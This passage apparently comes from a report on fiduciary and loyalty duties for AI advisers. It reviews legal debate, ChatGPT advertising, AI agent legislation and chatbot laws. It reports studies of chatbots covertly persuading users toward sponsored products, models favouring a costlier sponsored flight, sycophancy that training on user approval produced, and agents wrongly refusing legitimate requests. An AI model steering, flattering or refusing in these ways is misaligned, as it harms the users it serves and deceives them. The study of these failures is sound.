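Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale, proposed extending these duties to many online companies, which he called "information fiduciaries". Lawyers encourage clients to trust them, and clients depend on their expertise and cannot easily monitor their work. Online companies also ask for trust, but they keep their operations secret, and users cannot follow what happens to their data. Balkin accepted that a company's duties might be narrower than a doctor's, depending on its business and the kind of trust it encourages. In a 2014 post on his blog, Balkinization, he wrote that a company would have to consider whether its use of data created a conflict of interest, and might have to tell users how it used their data.

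Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that the comparison with doctors fails for a company like Facebook. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also pointed out that Facebook provides a communications network, not individual professional judgement, and does not need most of the data it collects to run that network. Most users did not know that Facebook classified their interests, so they could hardly have agreed to it. Khan and Pozen feared that fiduciary duties would distract lawmakers from the business model and market power that cause the harm.

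Tuch (2020) answered the point about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a new law gave a company duties to its users, directors who deliberately ignored them would be liable, even if doing so raised profits. Financial firms already work under similar rules, and Tuch found no sign that courts had struggled with divided loyalties at those firms. He added that strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties rather than an objection to them.

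Tuch's legal argument is convincing, but a company funded by advertisers would still be tempted to interpret its duties narrowly, and its users would rarely notice a breach. The legal conflict may also be milder for AI companies than it was for Facebook. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

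Khan and Pozen's other objections apply less well to AI advisers. A chatbot gives the nurse individual judgements and needs to know about her savings and shifts to give good ones, so it resembles a lawyer more than a social network does. The objection about consent remains strong, though, because she cannot know everything her file contains or how the provider uses it.

Balkin's proposal has had little effect on the law so far. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* says that no court had recognised an information fiduciary, and recommends using the idea as a model for legislation. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, blames the failure on the nature of digital platforms, not on fiduciary thinking itself. He also describes a newer proposal by Ian Ayres and Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards. A court would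 then ask whether a chatbot's conduct met the standard expected of a loyal adviser, without having to settle whether a chatbot can have motives.

### Loyalty duties for AI assistants

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational AI systems in general should meet a fiduciary standard, and that designers should build them with this in mind. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a narrower proposal for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight. They would place the duty on the companies that build and run an agent, because software has no assets with which to compensate anyone. The companies would have to:

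- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests
- get informed consent before using the data for anything except the user's task, including advertising and model training
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones

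Under this proposal, the duty would apply only when an agent acts on the user's behalf, and at first mainly in fields such as health care and finance. A chatbot might owe the nurse this duty if it sent her resignation letter, but not if it only persuaded her to resign, even though the advice would probably matter more than sending the letter.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Warner, has the same limit. It covers software that a user authorises to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. Under the June draft, such an agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause foreseeable harm, or go against her reasonable expectations. It must not use her data for advertising or profiling, and it must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The user cannot waive these duties, so a provider could not escape them through its terms of service. Providers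 would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules.

U.S. Senate records show that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 and that it went to the commerce committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these duties could push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees, and that sellers might try to influence the agents instead of their users. A loyal agent could then still recommend the wrong course because it relied on a misleading web page.

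Lawmakers would also have to decide how strict the duty should be, as *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) points out. A strict duty might forbid a provider from earning anything from what it knows about the nurse. A weaker one might forbid only uses that harm her, so she would again have to prove that the advice was bad.

Loyalty requires more than avoiding conflicts of interest. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests AI agents on 47 scenarios based on fiduciary duties. One failure it identifies is refusing a legitimate request because the agent wrongly doubts its authority to act. A chatbot that never told the nurse anything definite would not serve her, even though it would earn no commission from her.

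### Advertising in late 2026

ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly since OpenAI began testing it in the United States in February 2026. By October, it was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can remove them by accepting lower usage limits.

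According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. They appear below the answer, carry a label, and are not shown near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see conversations or memories. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, ChatGPT is not like the adviser on commission in the course example.

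But the separation of memory from advertising that Pogorelec described in August ends when a user opts in to personalised advertisements. OpenAI says that past chats and memory can then also affect which advertisements she sees. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model uses several turns of a conversation to infer what the user is looking for.

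Suppose the nurse uses the free plan with personalisation on. She asks whether to resign, and the answer mentions her four months of savings. OpenAI does not list work or money among its sensitive topics, and it accepts some advertisers of financial services, so an advertisement for a loan might appear under honest advice about her job. The advertisement would be labelled as paid, and she could ask why she was seeing it. A strict duty of loyalty would still forbid the provider to use her file this way. OpenAI's current rules protect her answers and keep her data from advertisers, but they allow OpenAI to profit from knowing what she needs.

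### Whether people notice commercial steering

If a provider let sponsors influence its chatbot's answers, most users would probably not notice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

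The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
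| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion in conversation nearly tripled how often people chose them. The warning and labels made no significant difference, although the results do not rule out a reduction of about 12 percentage points. Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's sales by about a third but made the steering much harder to detect. Most people who missed the steering did not suspect any. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing bias, and those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

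The experiment measures how far a chatbot can steer people but not how much the steering harms them. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. People might resist more when choosing something that matters more to them than a free book. But these chatbots had no stored information about the participants, and chatbots that did might steer people more.

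Sponsored recommendations can also leave people worse off. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, given only a gentle instruction to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling people about a conflict of interest can harm them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When advisers paid for high estimates had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not enough, so they did worse than people who weren't told about the conflict.

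Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that the advisers exaggerated because they expected to be distrusted, and felt freer to do so once they had given a warning. A chatbot has no conscience, but it could learn to exaggerate in the same way if its provider trained it on sales, since training would favour whatever still sold the course after the label appeared. The book experiment could not detect this, because its chatbots followed fixed instructions and did not learn from their sales.

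Disclosure is still useful to someone who can act on it. If the nurse learns that her chatbot earns a fee from recruitment agencies, she can ask a careers adviser who doesn't. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure cannot replace a duty of loyalty, because people can act on it only if they have time, skill and an alternative, and they never see the options an AI system left out.

### Training on approval

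An adviser without sponsors can still learn to please its user instead of helping her. The best-documented case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. In some cases it had also seen memory make the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

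Users in Sharma and colleagues' study also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so the problem goes beyond one faulty update. Subscriptions do not remove the problem, because a provider that wants the nurse to renew also gains from pleasing her. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check this, and time is only one measure of how much people like a product.

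In such cases nobody has sacrificed the nurse's interests to benefit a third party, so the duty of care may fit better than the duty of loyalty. A doctor who prescribed whatever earned the best reviews would be negligent even if he believed that happy patients were well treated. A careful provider would compare what users approve of with how they fare later, and stop training on approval where the two diverge. This is difficult with personal advice because the results take so long to appear.

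### What the law requires now

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

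These conditions don't cover most of what the nurse has reason to worry about. A chatbot that used her shortage of money to push her into a ruinous loan might break the law, but one that recommended a mediocre course because of a commission probably would not, since the harm might not count as significant. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that the Act's rules for high-risk systems can miss harms such as hidden commissions because the rules depend on a system's intended use.

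In the United States, New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Its definition includes remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Providers must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

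California's law, as enacted in 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers systems capable of meeting a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Providers must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A general chatbot that the nurse talks to every evening may fall under this definition more easily than under New York's, which excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for purposes such as research or technical help.

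These protections are useful for people in crisis and for children, but they do not require loyalty. A companion could remind the nurse every three hours that it isn't human, which she already knows, and spend the time in between recommending a sponsored course. Existing consumer law covers part of this gap, since the FTC's endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect the credibility of a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to AI agents, but it is unclear how the FTC will enforce them.

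### Correcting, deleting and moving the file

Users already have some control over what an adviser remembers. In ChatGPT, the nurse can ask what it remembers about her, type a correction into the memory summary, and often see which past chat or file contributed to an answer. If the summary records that her manager "humiliated" her, she can change the word to "criticised".

Deleting every record of the incident takes more work. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from conversations, so deleting a conversation may leave the memory in place. She has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she first mentioned the incident, and any copies in the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off leaves old conversations in her history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it back on.

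The same controls let her run a simple version of the changed-facts test. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not add to her memories, and before starting a chat she can choose whether it uses the existing ones. She could ask whether she should resign, several times with her memories and several times without them, and compare the answers. The unpersonalised setting also switches off her custom instructions and plugins, so a difference might not come from memory alone. But if the chatbot recommended staying whenever it lacked her file, she would know to check what was in it.

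Dorri and Zwick propose changes that would require less of users. A provider could let memories expire after a set time, separate memories from different parts of life, and give users the same access to the shared record as the company has. OpenAI's project-only memory, which keeps each project's conversations separate, is a step towards the second. Each limit on memory has a drawback, though. If the chatbot's memories expired after six months, it might be unable to remind the nurse that she had once been glad she stayed.

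Being able to switch advisers would give her some protection even if she could not inspect the provider. European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in a form other services can read, the data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from that data. Those inferences may be the most useful part of an adviser's file. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project is developing a protocol that would connect chatbots to separate memory managers, so that she could change advisers and keep her record.

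A portable file would also make second opinions less independent, since both chatbots would read the same account of her manager. For a second opinion, she would do better to give the new chatbot only facts she can verify, such as her savings and pension.

### Outside assessors

The nurse could not use any of these controls to find out how the provider trained its model or whether it kept her file separate from its sales. Only someone with access to the company can check that, and in late 2026 two large providers began to give outsiders such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators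 have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is better evidence than a company's own statement, and it is a form of outside checking that Manzini and colleagues call for. But bank examiners have legal powers, while these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they examine. They are also mainly experts in dangerous capabilities, deception by models and how models work internally. They may discover that a model misleads people, which would matter to the nurse. But if they found that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control, she still would not know whether it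 gives sound career advice, whether stored complaints distort that advice, or whether advertising affects it.

An assessor of loyalty would need to run other checks, such as comparing advice with and without a sponsor, finding out what the provider rewarded in training, and tracing which parts of a user's file reach the advertising system. It would have to repeat these checks after major updates. Warner's draft bill provides for certification bodies that would publish standards and reassess agents periodically. No such body could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. A body's approval would create a presumption that the provider was complying with its duties, which others could challenge with evidence. Like the rest of the bill, certification would cover agents that act for the nurse online, but not a chatbot that only tells her to resign.
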